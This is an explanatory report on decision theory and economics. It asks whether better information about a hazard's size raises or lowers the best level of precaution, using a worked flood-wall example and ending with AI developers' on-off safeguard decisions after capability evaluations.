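# Can better information about a hazard's size lower the optimal precaution against it?

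## The question and the concepts it needs

A town that needs a flood wall often has to choose its height before hydrologists have finished surveying the river. A higher wall costs more, but a wall that is too low leaves the town with flood damage. The finished survey may raise the estimate of the likely flood, lower it, or leave it unchanged but rule out the extremes. Should the town then want a higher wall, a lower one, or the one it had already planned? Economists and decision theorists study the general form of this problem, in which someone pays for protection against a hazard of uncertain size and learns more about that size before or after paying. Companies that develop AI models face a version of it when they decide how tightly to restrict a model before they have finished testing whether it could help someone cause severe harm.

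Better information can raise the optimal level of precaution, lower it or leave it unchanged. The direction depends on features of the problem, including how steeply damage rises with the hazard's size, whether crossing some threshold causes a large loss, how likely extreme losses are, whether the decision-maker can revise the choice later, whether learning requires exposure to the hazard, and who else sees the evidence.

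### Three comparisons

People who disagree about the question are often comparing different things. Suppose the town planned a four-metre wall, but builds a three-metre one after surveyors report a milder river than expected. This is a before-and-after comparison between the precaution planned before a particular survey result and the precaution chosen after it. The answer depends on what the survey finds.

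A regional government deciding whether to pay for surveys in a hundred such towns wants to know whether the towns will build more wall in total with the surveys than without them, since some results will alarm and others will reassure. This average comparison is between the precaution people choose without information and the mean of what they choose after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. The surveys can increase the total even if a reassuring result leads one town to build a smaller wall.

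The survey may take ten years, but the town has to build something now. A further comparison, the prospect comparison, is therefore between the wall the town would build today if it expected to learn more later and the wall it would build if it expected to learn nothing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two economies that face the same risk and differ only in the scientific information they expect. They describe two opposing effects: waiting lets society fit its effort to the true severity, but a plan to wait also leaves a larger risk to bear later. Because the town must decide before it learns anything, evidence about how people react to results is not enough to show whether the prospect of learning makes today's wall higher or lower.

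### Precaution, hazard size and belief

A precaution is a costly action, taken before harm occurs, that reduces the harm's probability or size. *Prevention and precaution*, an economics survey by Courbage, Rey and Treich, distinguishes self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. Sprinklers are self-insurance against fire, and stronger locks are self-protection against burglary. Good brakes do both, because they make a crash less likely and less violent. The survey reserves "precaution" for temporary measures against a risk that people expect to understand better later, and calls the rest "prevention". This report uses the wider sense because a town may have to build something permanent.

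Hazard size is the uncertain quantity that determines how much harm follows if nobody acts. For the river, it might be the height of the worst flood in the wall's lifetime. The prior is the set of probabilities the decision-maker holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set held afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by weighting each possibility according to how well it accounts for the evidence. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the standard warning that even after strong evidence for an unlikely possibility, it can remain unlikely. Suppose one person in a hundred has a medical condition, and a test is positive for 95% of people who have it and 5% of people who do not. A positive result raises the probability that a patient has the condition from 1% to only about 16%.

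Narrowing is a change of belief that reduces the spread of the hazard's possible sizes but leaves the expected size the same. It therefore separates the effect of knowing more from the effect of good or bad news about the expected size. Narrowing is rarer than it sounds, as some arithmetic will show.

### A running example

Let the hazard size be 2, 6 or 10, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Let the damage, if nobody guards against it, equal the size squared: 4, 36 or 100. The mean size is 6. The expected damage is

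1/4 × 4 + 1/2 × 36 + 1/4 × 100 = 1 + 18 + 25 = 44.

A hazard of exactly the mean size would do damage of 36. Expected damage is 8 higher because going from size 6 to 10 adds 64 to the damage, while going from 6 to 2 removes only 32. A damage function that rises faster as the hazard gets larger is called convex. The average of a convex function's values is always at least as large as the function's value at the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. If damage were proportional to size, say 6 per unit, the three possible damages would be 12, 36 and 60, and expected damage would be 36, the same as the damage at the mean size.

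When damage is the square of the hazard's size, the gap equals the variance of the size, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Expected damage is therefore the mean size squared plus the variance. Here the distances from the mean are 4, 0 and 4, so the variance is 1/4 × 16 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 16 = 8. If the town learns that the size is certainly 6, its mean estimate stays at 6, but its expected unguarded damage falls from 44 to 36.

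The best height of the wall depends on marginal damage, the extra damage from one more unit of unguarded hazard. Total expected damage can fall without reducing the damage that the last metre of wall prevents, so a fall in the total does not by itself mean that the town should build less.

### Why posteriors average to the prior

Before a survey, the decision-maker's expectation of the posterior must equal the prior. Liang's intuition is that a person who expects to change her mind in a known direction has no reason to wait for the evidence. The rule holds for the probability of every event, so it also holds for the mean size and the expected damage from an unguarded hazard.

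Four sources of information about the running example show what the rule allows. A full survey reveals the exact size. A noisy gauge reads "high" when the size is 10, "low" when it is 2, and either with equal chance when it is 6. An upper-end test shows only whether the size is 10, and a middle test shows only whether it is 6.

| Source | Result | Chance | Mean size | Variance | Expected damage |
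|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| Full survey | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| | 6 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| | 10 | 1/4 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Noisy gauge | low | 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| | high | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 68 |
| Upper-end test | not 10 | 3/4 | 4.67 | 3.56 | 25.33 |
| | 10 | 1/4 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Middle test | 6 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| | not 6 | 1/2 | 6 | 16 | 52 |

For every source, the chance-weighted mean size is 6 and the chance-weighted damage is 44. So it is inconsistent to expect an evaluation to bring good news on balance. Good news can still be more likely than bad news. The upper-end test gives a reassuring result three times in four, but that result lowers the mean size by only 1.33, while an alarming result raises it by 4. A long run of reassuring results from this kind of test is compatible with a correct prior.

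The rule applies to the decision-maker's own beliefs. An outsider who thinks the town too pessimistic can coherently expect the survey to bring the town good news. The averaging requirement is almost the only limit on what a source might do. Liang shows that if a prior rules nothing out, any set of posteriors that averages to it could come from some source.

Averaged over the possible results, the posterior variance can never exceed the prior variance, but a single result can raise it. When the middle test excludes size 6, the variance doubles from 8 to 16, so the town has learned something about its river but is less certain of the hazard's size. Liang states that the average posterior variance equals the prior variance minus the variance of the posterior mean. A source that never moves the mean therefore cannot reduce the variance on average. The middle test is such a source, so one of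 its results narrows the spread and the other widens it. With a bell-shaped prior and bell-shaped measurement error, every result reduces the variance by the same amount, but the mean almost always moves as well.

### When one source is better than another

"Better information" needs a definition that does not depend on who is using it. The usual one comes from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). One source is better than another if every decision-maker, whatever the prior and the stakes, does at least as well with it. An equivalent condition, which is easier to check, is that someone could reproduce the worse source's results by adding noise to the better source's, a process called garbling. The noisy gauge is a garbling of the full survey because someone could reproduce its readings from the survey's answer by writing "high" for 10 and "low" for 2, and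 tossing a coin for 6.

Liang works through a case with two equally likely states and a reading that is right three times in four. One reading moves the probability of a given state from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4. Two independent readings move it to 9/10 or 1/10 when they agree, and leave it at 1/2 when they conflict. The pair is better in Blackwell's sense, because anyone who has both readings can ignore one. Better information in this sense is at least as useful to every decision-maker, but it may not be strictly more useful to any of those actually facing a decision. For example, the second reading has no value to a person who only has to guess the state, because she guesses right three times in four with or without it.

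Most pairs of sources can't be ranked by how informative they are. For example, the upper-end test suits a town that fears only the largest flood, while the middle test suits someone who needs to know whether the size is 6, and neither test is a garbling of the other. When a developer or regulator calls one evaluation more informative than another, the claim is usually true for only some decisions.

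In Blackwell's order, a better source spreads the possible posteriors further apart. With no information, the only posterior is the prior; with the full survey, the posteriors are certainties at 2, 6 and 10. This confuses newcomers, but the spread is between the beliefs that different results would produce, and it does not make the hazard any riskier. Gollier and colleagues write of their two economies, "The risk is the same in each economy; only the experts differ."

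### The value of information, and its silence about precaution

The value of information is how much expected total cost falls when a person decides after seeing the evidence instead of before. Expected total cost is the cost of precaution plus the expected remaining damage. For a person who decides alone and minimises expected cost, free information never has a negative value. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and Skyrms lays out its steps in *The Value of Knowledge*. Without the evidence, the person must pick one action for all possible results, but with it she can pick the action with the lowest expected cost for each result. She could still pick the same action every time, so being able to vary it cannot raise her expected cost, and it lowers that cost if a different action would be better after some possible result. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in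 the 1920s, and Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner, a paper Hosiasson published in 1931, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

Jensen's inequality also applies here. For any fixed action, expected cost is linear in the probabilities. The lowest expected cost at each belief is the minimum of these linear functions, which is concave, so spreading beliefs apart lowers the average cost.

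Skyrms states that the proof assumes the observation does not alter the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The decision-maker must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. But Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise, such as "somewhere between 10% and 30%", under the plausible existing theories of how such people decide.

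It also matters that the planner acts alone, because when several parties react to the same news, each may do something that hurts the others. In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) describes games in which more precise public information makes permanent collapse more likely, because small shifts in shared belief trigger the actions that cause it. He only sketches the proofs, and he calculates the chance of survival while holding the players' strategies fixed. His result therefore does not contradict Good's theorem for a lone planner who rethinks after each piece of evidence.

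Good's theorem is about cost and does not determine the amount of precaution. Suppose the town in the running example can buy only one wall, which stops all damage. If the wall costs 50, an uninformed town does not build, since its expected damage is 44. After a full survey it builds if the size is 10, so the chance of a wall rises from 0 to 1/4, and expected total cost falls from 44 to 31.5. If the wall costs 40, the uninformed town builds, because 40 is less than 44. After the full survey it builds only at size 10, because the damage at size 6 is 36, so the chance of a wall falls from 1 to 1/4, and expected total cost falls from 40 to 29. The survey is worth having in both cases, but changing only the price of the wall reverses the survey's effect on the average amount of precaution.

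## How a narrower estimate changes the best level of precaution

The wall's price determined the answer in that example because the town could only build a whole wall or none. Most precautions can be adjusted by degrees. A town can add half a metre to a wall, flood-proof another street or inspect a dam once more a year. Suppose that the town can choose any amount, chooses only once and minimises expected total cost. Just before it chooses, the middle test shows that the hazard size is 6. The mean stays at 6, but the variance falls from 8 to 0. The next section covers what the town would do on average over all the results the test could have given.

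### The marginal-benefit condition

Let a be the amount of precaution, c(a) its cost, and D(a, X) the damage that remains when the hazard size is X. The town minimises

c(a) + E[D(a, X)],

where E stands for the average over the possible sizes, weighted by their probabilities. A little more precaution adds something to the cost and prevents some damage. The damage prevented by one more small unit is the marginal benefit, B(a, X), and it usually depends on the hazard's size. As long as the expected marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost, buying more lowers the total. The town should therefore stop where

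marginal cost = E[B(a, X)].

This condition gives the best amount if the two sides cross only once, as they do when each further unit costs more or prevents less harm than the one before. If even the first unit costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, the best amount is zero.

The test result does not change the price of building, but it replaces the average marginal benefit over the sizes 2, 6 and 10 with the marginal benefit at 6. If the marginal benefit is convex in the hazard's size, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is higher than the value at 6, so narrowing the estimate lowers the expected marginal benefit and therefore the best level of precaution. If the marginal benefit is concave, narrowing raises the best level of precaution, and if it is linear, narrowing has no effect.

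The effect on the best level of precaution therefore depends on the curvature of the marginal benefit, which can differ from the curvature of the damage. Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, make the same distinction in the theory of saving. Average utility under each of two risks determines which risk people prefer, while average marginal utility determines under which risk they save more.

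Jensen's inequality covers the case in which the town learns the size exactly. Evidence usually leaves some doubt, and the result for partial narrowing comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*. They asked when one uncertain quantity is more variable than another with the same mean, and they proved that three natural answers agree:

- the more variable quantity has the same distribution as the other plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever the other quantity's value;
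- it has more weight in the tails, because someone could produce it by repeatedly moving probability from the centre outwards without changing the mean (a mean-preserving spread);
- every risk-averse person, meaning anyone with a concave utility function, likes it no better than the other.

Undoing a mean-preserving spread therefore never raises the average of a convex function and never lowers that of a concave one, so the rule for the marginal benefit also holds when the belief narrows only partly. In the running example, any belief with a mean of 6 puts equal weight on sizes 2 and 10, so any result that reduces both weights equally narrows the belief in this sense.

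### Precautions that remove a share of the damage

Suppose that flood-proofing a share a of the town's buildings costs 50a² and removes the same share of the damage. Damage is still the square of the hazard's size, X, so the remaining damage is (1 − a)X². The marginal benefit of flood-proofing is X², which is convex in X, and the marginal cost is 100a. The town sets the marginal cost equal to the expected marginal benefit. This is 44 before the result, so the town flood-proofs 44% of its buildings, and 36 after it, so the town flood-proofs 36%.

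The expected square is the squared mean plus the variance, so the best share here is always (mean² + variance)/100. Each unit of variance that the evidence removes lowers the best level of flood-proofing by one percentage point.

With a precaution of this kind, the marginal benefit equals the damage that would occur without it, so knowing that damages are convex is enough to tell whether a narrower estimate raises or lowers the best level of precaution. For the all-or-nothing wall, the same fall from 44 to 36 changes the decision only if the wall's price is between 36 and 44.

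Upland reservoirs hold back a share of the water rather than a share of the damage. If they remove a fraction a of the hazard's size X, and damage is the square of size, damage falls from X² to (1 − a)²X². At a cost of 36a², the best fraction is 0.55 before the result and 0.50 after it. Narrowing the estimate lowers the best level of precaution here whenever damage equals size raised to a power above 1, because the marginal benefit of precaution is proportional to size raised to that same power.

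For other damage functions, the marginal benefit of shrinking the hazard mixes two effects. A larger hazard leaves more to shrink, and each unit removed may be worth more or less than the last. If y is the size that remains and d(y) is the damage it does, the marginal benefit is convex wherever −y·d′′′(y)/d′′(y) is below 2. Here d′′ is the rate at which marginal damage rises with y, and d′′′ is the rate at which d′′ itself rises. Menegatti and Peter (2022), in *Changes in Risky Benefits and in Risky Costs*, find the same cut-off for risk-averse people whose choice scales their exposure to a risk. More risk leads them to mitigate more if their relative prudence, a measure built from the second and third derivatives of utility, is below 2. Menegatti and Peter trace this line of work to a surprising result in Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971), *Increasing risk II*, that an investor who dislikes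 risk may sensibly take on more of an asset after its return becomes riskier. A cut-off on prudence is one way to exclude such cases.

### Why a smaller variance may not be enough

People often report an estimate's uncertainty as its variance or its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Reducing the variance while keeping the mean unchanged does not always have the same effects as narrowing the estimate.

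A forecast with a smaller variance can justify more precaution, even when the marginal benefit of precaution is convex in the hazard's size. For example, one forecast of a flood might give equal chances to sizes 3 and 9, while another gives a chance of 8/9 to size 5 and 1/9 to size 14. Both have a mean of 6, but the variance is 9 under the first and 8 under the second. If damage is the cube of size and flood-proofing a share a of the buildings costs 500a², the best share is the expected cube divided by 1,000. The expected cube is 378 under the first forecast and 416 under the second, so a town that switched to the second would raise its flood-proofing from 38% to 42% of buildings.

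The forecast with the smaller variance also includes a rare, very large flood, and cubing gives that flood a lot of weight. Neither forecast is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ordering distributions by mean-preserving spreads leaves many pairs unranked, and that variance ranks expectations correctly only for quadratic functions. This is why variance was enough when damage was the square of size.

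They also show that for any function that is convex in one range and concave in another, there is a sequence of ever-narrower beliefs along which the function's average moves one way and then back. If a precaution's marginal benefit has that shape, the town can't tell just from a narrower estimate whether the best level of precaution rises or falls, and has to do the calculation for its own case. Thresholds, discussed in a later section, produce this shape.

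### Precautions that subtract from the hazard

A relief channel takes the same amount off any flood. If a units of channel reduce a hazard of size X to X − a, the remaining damage is d(X − a) and the marginal benefit is the marginal damage at that reduced size, d′(X − a). Convex damages only mean that marginal damage rises with size. Whether the marginal benefit is also convex depends on the third derivative, d′′′. The direction of the change in precaution therefore depends on whether marginal damage rises at an increasing, constant or decreasing rate.

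Here are three convex damage functions with the same prior and test result. The middle columns give the marginal benefit of the first bit of channel, at a = 0.

| Damage from a remaining hazard of size x | Cost of channel | Marginal benefit at size 2 / 6 / 10 | Average over the prior | Best a before | Best a after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | a² | 4 / 12 / 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| x³ | 108a | 12 / 108 / 300 | 132 | 0.71 | 0 |
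| x^1.5 | 1.5√5·a (about 3.35a) | 2.12 / 3.67 / 4.74 | 3.55 | 0.55 | 1 |

For squared damage, the marginal benefit is 2(X − a), which is linear in X, so a possible flood of 10 raises its average as much as a possible flood of 2 lowers it. Marginal cost equals average marginal benefit when 2a = 2(6 − a), both before and after the result, so the town builds 3 units in either case.

For cubed damage, the marginal benefit is 3(X − a)². Before the result the condition is

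108 = 3[(6 − a)² + 8],

where the 8 is the variance. This gives (6 − a)² = 28 and a = 0.71. Once the town knows that the size is 6, the 8 disappears, the condition becomes 108 = 3(6 − a)², and the best amount is 0. Only the chance of a very large flood had justified a channel at this price.

When damage is size to the power 1.5, each extra unit of flood does more harm than the one before, but the increases get smaller. The marginal benefit of precaution, 1.5√(X − a), is therefore concave in X. Before the result, the best level of precaution is where the average of √(X − a) equals √5, which gives a = 0.55. Afterwards the condition is √(6 − a) = √5, so a = 1. The town should therefore build almost twice as much channel, even though the result lowers the expected damage without a channel from 15.96 to 14.70.

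If the flood were of size 2, a channel would prevent less damage than it cost. That possibility lowered the channel's expected benefit more than the chance of a flood of size 10 raised it, so ruling out both extremes raises the expected benefit and strengthens the case for building.

With the same damage function, a different precaution can reverse the effect. If damage is size to the power 1.5 and the town flood-proofs a share a of its buildings at a cost of 50a², the narrower estimate lowers the best share from 0.16 to 0.15. So predicting the direction of the change requires knowing how the precaution acts on the hazard, not just that damages are convex.

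The size of the change depends on curvature and on how steeply the marginal benefit and marginal cost change with a. For a modest spread, the expected marginal benefit differs from its value at the mean by about half its second derivative in X times the variance. In the cubed case that is ½ × 6 × 8 = 24. Each unit of channel lowers the marginal benefit by about 36 near a = 0, and the marginal cost is constant, so the approximate change is 24/36 = 0.67, close to the exact 0.71. If the marginal cost also rose steeply with a, the same evidence would change the choice much less, which may be why a town changes its plans only slightly after a survey that greatly narrows its estimate.

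### Certainty equivalence

The squared case is a simple instance of a general result, certainty equivalence. Expected damage there is

E[(X − a)²] = (6 − a)² + 8.

The 8 stays the same however much channel the town builds. It raises the town's expected cost but doesn't affect the choice, so the town can act as if the mean were the true size. Expected total cost falls by 8, from 26 before the result to 18 after it. This is a relief to the town, but it doesn't come from a better decision, since the town builds 3 units either way. It would also build 3 after the test's other result, because that result leaves the mean at 6 too. The middle test therefore has no value to this town.

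Herbert Simon published the theorem in 1956, and Henri Theil generalised it in 1957. Both were interested in planners who act repeatedly as new shocks arrive. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil describes a planner who first finds the best plan as if there were no uncertainty, then replaces the unknown quantities with their expected values. This procedure gives the right action when the objective is quadratic and actions have linear effects. QuantEcon's computational lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this by solving one such problem for shocks with standard deviations from 0 to 3. The best response to the current state is the same in every case, while the expected loss increases in proportion to the variance of the shocks.

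For the best estimate to be all that matters, the theorem requires damage to be quadratic in what remains of the hazard, even when the precaution overshoots. With 3 units of channel, a flood of size 2 leaves the river 1 unit below its intended level, and the formula counts this as a damage of 1, as if boats had run aground. If overshooting were harmless, marginal damage would be zero until the flood exceeded the channel and would rise in a straight line from there. Marginal damage would then be convex, and the best channel would be 3.14 units before the result and 3 after. The difference is small, and it disappears if the channel costs 2a² instead of a², since the town then builds 2 units and never overshoots.

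### Precautions that change only the probability of a loss

Inspecting a dam is a form of self-protection, since it makes a failure less likely but no less harmful. If p(a) is the probability of failure and L the loss, expected total cost is c(a) + p(a)E[L], provided that the inspections affect the probability in the same way whatever the loss would be. The best amount satisfies

marginal cost = (fall in probability per extra unit of a) × E[L].

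For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected cost, the condition for self-protection set out by Courbage and colleagues depends on the loss only through its mean. Suppose the loss is 2, 6 or 10 with the usual chances, and inspections at level a cost 5a² and reduce the probability of failure from 1/2 to (1 − a)/2. The condition is 10a = ½ × 6, so the best level is 0.3. It is still 0.3 if the person learns that the loss would be exactly 6. Risk aversion can change this, as a later section explains.

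The result holds only if the narrower estimate is of the loss itself. If the town instead learns that the flood released by a failure would have size 6, and damage is the square of size, the expected loss falls from 44 to 36 and inspections lose some of their value. Removing a share of the probability then has the same effect on expected damage as removing that share of the damage. Evidence that "reduced uncertainty without changing the expected hazard" may have left the expected water level unchanged but still changed the expected monetary loss, which is what matters for this type of precaution.

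A similar argument applies when the probability of a loss is uncertain. If a precaution reduces the size of the loss, its expected marginal benefit is the probability of the loss times the reduction in size. The town then needs only its expected probability to choose a level of precaution, however unsure it is of the true probability.

Difficulties arise if the probability and the loss are uncertain together and larger losses are also likelier. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.1 when the loss would be 2, 0.2 when it would be 6 and 0.3 when it would be 10. The expected loss is

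1/4 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 1.2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.4,

but a loss of 6 with a probability of 0.2 has an expected cost of only 1.2. If the town learns that both quantities are at their means, it should spend less on a precaution that cuts the probability by a given share, even though neither mean has changed and the town is risk-neutral. Multiplying two separate best estimates would have hidden the difference.

### Uncertainty about how well a precaution works

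In all these cases the town knew what a unit of precaution would do. Often a town is less sure of the precaution's effect than of the hazard. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this kind of uncertainty for governments and central banks, and found that uncertainty about a policy's effects significantly changes which policy is best.

Let the hazard size be 6 for certain, and let each unit of dredging lower the river by e, an unknown amount with mean 1 and variance s². The town wants the river at its normal level, and damage is the square of the distance from it. It minimises

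E[(6 − ea)²] = (6 − a)² + s²a².

The term (6 − a)² comes from the distance the town expects to leave. The term s²a² comes from the dredging itself, because more dredging makes the final level harder to predict. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = 6/(1 + s²).

Suppose a unit of dredging has a 1/4 chance of having no effect, a 1/2 chance of working as designed, and a 1/4 chance of having twice the designed effect. Then s² is 0.5 and the best amount is 4. The town plans to fall short of its target by 2, and its expected damage is 4 + 8 = 12. If it aimed for the full 6, its expected damage would be 18. If a trial shows that the dredging works exactly as designed, the best amount rises from 4 to 6 and the expected damage falls to zero.

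The marginal-benefit rule leads to the same result when e is unknown instead of X. One more unit of dredging prevents damage of 2e(6 − ea), or 12e − 2ae², which is concave in e. Another unit prevents little damage when dredging is weak, and also when it is strong, because little of the hazard is then left to remove. Narrowing the range of e therefore increases the expected marginal benefit.

If the flood's size is uncertain again, and unrelated to e, expected damage rises by the variance of 8 for every choice of a, so the best amount is still 6/(1 + s²). *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England study from 1999, draws the same contrast for interest rates: uncertainty about a policy's effects changes the policy-maker's incentives, while uncertainty that is only added to the outcome does not. In the town's case, the best amount of dredging rises by half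 if a trial confirms the dredger's expected performance, but stays the same if a survey confirms the expected flood.

The best amount of dredging changes if its effectiveness depends on the size of the flood. Suppose dredging works twice as well as designed against a flood of 2, as designed against a flood of 6, and not at all against a flood of 10. The best amount is then 2.67 instead of 4. Evidence that the flood will be 6 also shows that dredging will work as designed, so the town should increase the amount to 6.

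Uncertainty about e lowers the best amount of dredging even without a penalty for overshooting, which many precautions lack, as long as dredging has a cost. If that cost is a² and overshooting is harmless, the best amount is 2.4 while e might be 0, 1 or 2, and 3 once the town knows that e is 1. Neither amount overshoots for any possible value of e. If dredging were free, as in the formula, and overshooting were harmless, the town would lose nothing by dredging far too much.

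In insurance economics, Courbage and colleagues report a related result from Hiebert (1989) on precautions that reduce the size of a loss. More precaution makes the outcome less variable when the loss is uncertain, but more variable when the precaution's effectiveness is uncertain. They also describe work by Briys and co-authors (1991) on precautions that may fail. Such a precaution controls one risk but creates another, because the buyer may have paid for something that does not work and will find out only when the loss comes.

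Brainard's result can reverse when damage rises very steeply and the town wants to remove nearly all of the hazard. In one example, damage is the cube of the remaining hazard, the hazard is known to be 6, overshooting does no harm, and a units of dredging cost 3a. If the town knows that each unit removes exactly 1, it buys 5 units and leaves a hazard of 1. If each unit might remove 0.8, 1 or 1.2, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, it buys about 5.2. With only 5 units, weak dredging would leave a hazard of 2, which does eight times the damage of a hazard of 1, so a little extra dredging is worth buying. With cubed damage, the marginal benefit is concave in e, the amount each unit removes, as long as the precaution removes less than two-thirds of the hazard, and convex beyond that. Better knowledge of how well a precaution works therefore raises the best amount when the precaution is partial,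 and can lower it when the town has been buying extra in case the precaution works poorly.

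## How much precaution an evaluation produces on average

A report that the flood will be of size 6 is only one of the survey's possible results, and the average comparison weights each result by its probability. Let a be the fraction of the damage that a town removes. If the town does nothing, the damage will be 4, 36 or 100, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A town with the full survey knows which of these it faces. A town that chooses blind, meaning without the full survey, expects damage of 44 if it does nothing.

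### Why the cost of precaution determines the direction

Let D be the damage that the town expects if it does nothing, given what it knows. The town minimises

c(a) + (1 − a)D,

so it raises a until the marginal cost equals D. Each value of D therefore has a best level of precaution, and the rule linking the two is the town's response. The blind choice is the response to 44. Average precaution is the mean of the responses to 4, 36 and 100, weighted by their chances. Because 44 is the weighted mean of those three damages, Jensen's inequality applies again. If the response is concave, average precaution is lower than the blind choice. If it is convex, average precaution is higher, and if it is a straight line, the two are equal.

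The shape of the response of precaution to expected damage depends on how the slope of marginal cost changes. If marginal cost gets steeper as precaution a rises (the third derivative of cost is positive), each extra unit of expected damage justifies a smaller increase in precaution than the last, so the response is concave. If marginal cost gets flatter, the third derivative is negative and the response is convex.

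| Cost of removing a fraction a | Best a if damage is 4 / 36 / 100 | Average a with the survey | Blind a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50a² | 0.04 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| −4 ln(1 − a) | 0 / 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| (200/3)a^1.5 | 0.00 / 0.13 / 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

With the logarithmic cost, raising precaution from 90% to 99% costs as much as raising it from zero to 90%. The most alarming result therefore raises precaution only from 91% to 96%, while the most reassuring one lowers it to zero. With the cost (200/3)a^1.5, the marginal cost rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Without an evaluation, the town removes only 19% of the damage, so good news can't lower precaution by much, but the worst news raises it to 100%.

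Learning that the size was 6 lowered D from 44 to 36, so convex damages were enough to determine how that result affected precaution. But other results raise D, and its average over all results stays at 44. Convex damages therefore don't determine how an evaluation changes precaution on average.

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, prove a more general version for people whose best action rises with some unknown state of the world. Better information lowers the average action if the net marginal benefit of acting is concave in the action and becomes less sensitive to the state as the action increases. It raises the average action if the net marginal benefit is convex and becomes more sensitive to the state. When the town removes a fraction of the damage, the net marginal benefit is D minus the marginal cost. Its sensitivity to D is the same at every level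 of action, so only the cost curve matters.

With upland reservoirs that remove a fraction of the water, a survey can lower the average precaution even though the cost is quadratic. The more water the reservoirs already hold back, the less a further reservoir's benefit depends on the size of the flood. At the earlier cost of 36a², the town chooses a fraction of 0.55 without the survey. With the survey, it chooses 0.10, 0.50 or 0.74, which averages 0.46.

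Limits on the amount of precaution also change how a survey affects the average. If flood-proofing costs 25a², the town's best choice is a = D/50, but it can't remove more than all of the damage, so it stops at a = 1 when D is 100. The survey then lowers average precaution from 0.88 to 0.63. If flood-proofing costs 40a + 50a², it isn't worth starting until D exceeds 40. In that case the survey raises average precaution from 4% of the damage to 15%, because the town removes 60% in the worst case and nothing otherwise.

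The answer can also depend on whether one measures precaution by the fraction of buildings protected or by the money spent. If protecting a fraction a of the buildings costs 50a², the survey leaves the average fraction at 0.44 but raises average spending by 63%, from 9.68 to 15.76, because protecting every building in the worst case costs 50.

### Safeguards that are either on or off

A safeguard is a precaution applied to an AI model, such as restricted access, filters against misuse or stronger security. Developers often treat safeguards as either on or off. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they use capability assessments to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and should have safeguards.

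Suppose a model could do damage of 4, 36 or 100, with the same chances as before, and a safeguard would remove all of it. The decision is then the same as for the all-or-nothing wall. If the safeguard costs 40, a developer without an evaluation uses it, but a developer whose evaluation reveals the exact damage uses it only when the damage would be 100, which is a quarter of cases. If it costs 60, the developer without an evaluation doesn't use it, while the one with an evaluation still uses it in a quarter of cases.

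Information therefore tends to lead developers to relax safeguards they use by default and to add safeguards they don't. An evaluation can't trigger a safeguard that is already in place. If developers mostly relax safeguards after evaluations, this may be because they started out cautious rather than because the tests were too lenient.

Meteorologists study the same choice with a cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. In this model, a user can pay C to avoid a loss L from an event with probability p, such as ice on a road. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a user with no forecast either always acts or never acts, and pays the smaller of C and pL on average, while a user with a perfect forecast acts only when the event is coming and pays pC on average. For example, suppose ice forms on one night in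 ten and causes 1,000 in damage. Without a forecast, a council that can grit the road for 50 does so every night, while a council that must pay 150 never does. With a perfect forecast, both councils grit the road one night in ten.

The default can come from a regulator's decision rule rather than from the price. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) models two hypothetical regulators of toxic chemicals. A benefit-risk regulator chooses the reduction in exposure that minimises the sum of control costs and health costs. A target-risk regulator imposes a fixed 90% cut in exposure, but only once the 5th percentile of the estimated risk is above a target. If the evidence is unclear, this regulator asks for more data and imposes no control in the meantime.

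Under that rule, with a target of 40 for the damage, the regulator would leave the AI model's safeguard off before any test because the damage might be 4 or 100. It would do so even at a price of 40, which makes the safeguard worth having. A test that reveals the damage would lead the regulator to switch the safeguard on in a quarter of cases. If the regulator instead required proof that the damage was below 40 before allowing the safeguard to come off, the same test would lead to it being switched off in three-quarters of cases. The burden of proof therefore determines whether the test raises or lowers average precaution.

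### The value of the evaluation

At a price of 40, the evaluation lowers the expected total cost from 40 to 29, as the survey did for the wall, so it is worth 11. The 29 is 1/4 × 40 = 10 for the safeguard plus 1/4 × 4 + 1/2 × 36 = 19 for the remaining damage. At a price of 60, a developer without the evaluation buys no safeguard and expects damage of 44. With the evaluation, the expected total cost is 15 + 19 = 34, so the evaluation is worth 10.

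When the safeguard costs 40, the developer uses the evaluation to save an average of 30 on the safeguard and accepts an average of 19 in extra damage. Switching the safeguard off saves 36 if the damage is 4 and saves 4 if the damage is 36, for an average net gain of 11 over all possible damage levels. When the safeguard costs 60, the developer spends an average of 15 more on it and prevents an average of 25 in damage. The average net gain of 10 comes from the worst case, where switching the safeguard on saves 40. Both gains are positive, in line with Good's theorem, because the developer departs from the choice it would make without the evaluation only when another choice has a lower total cost.

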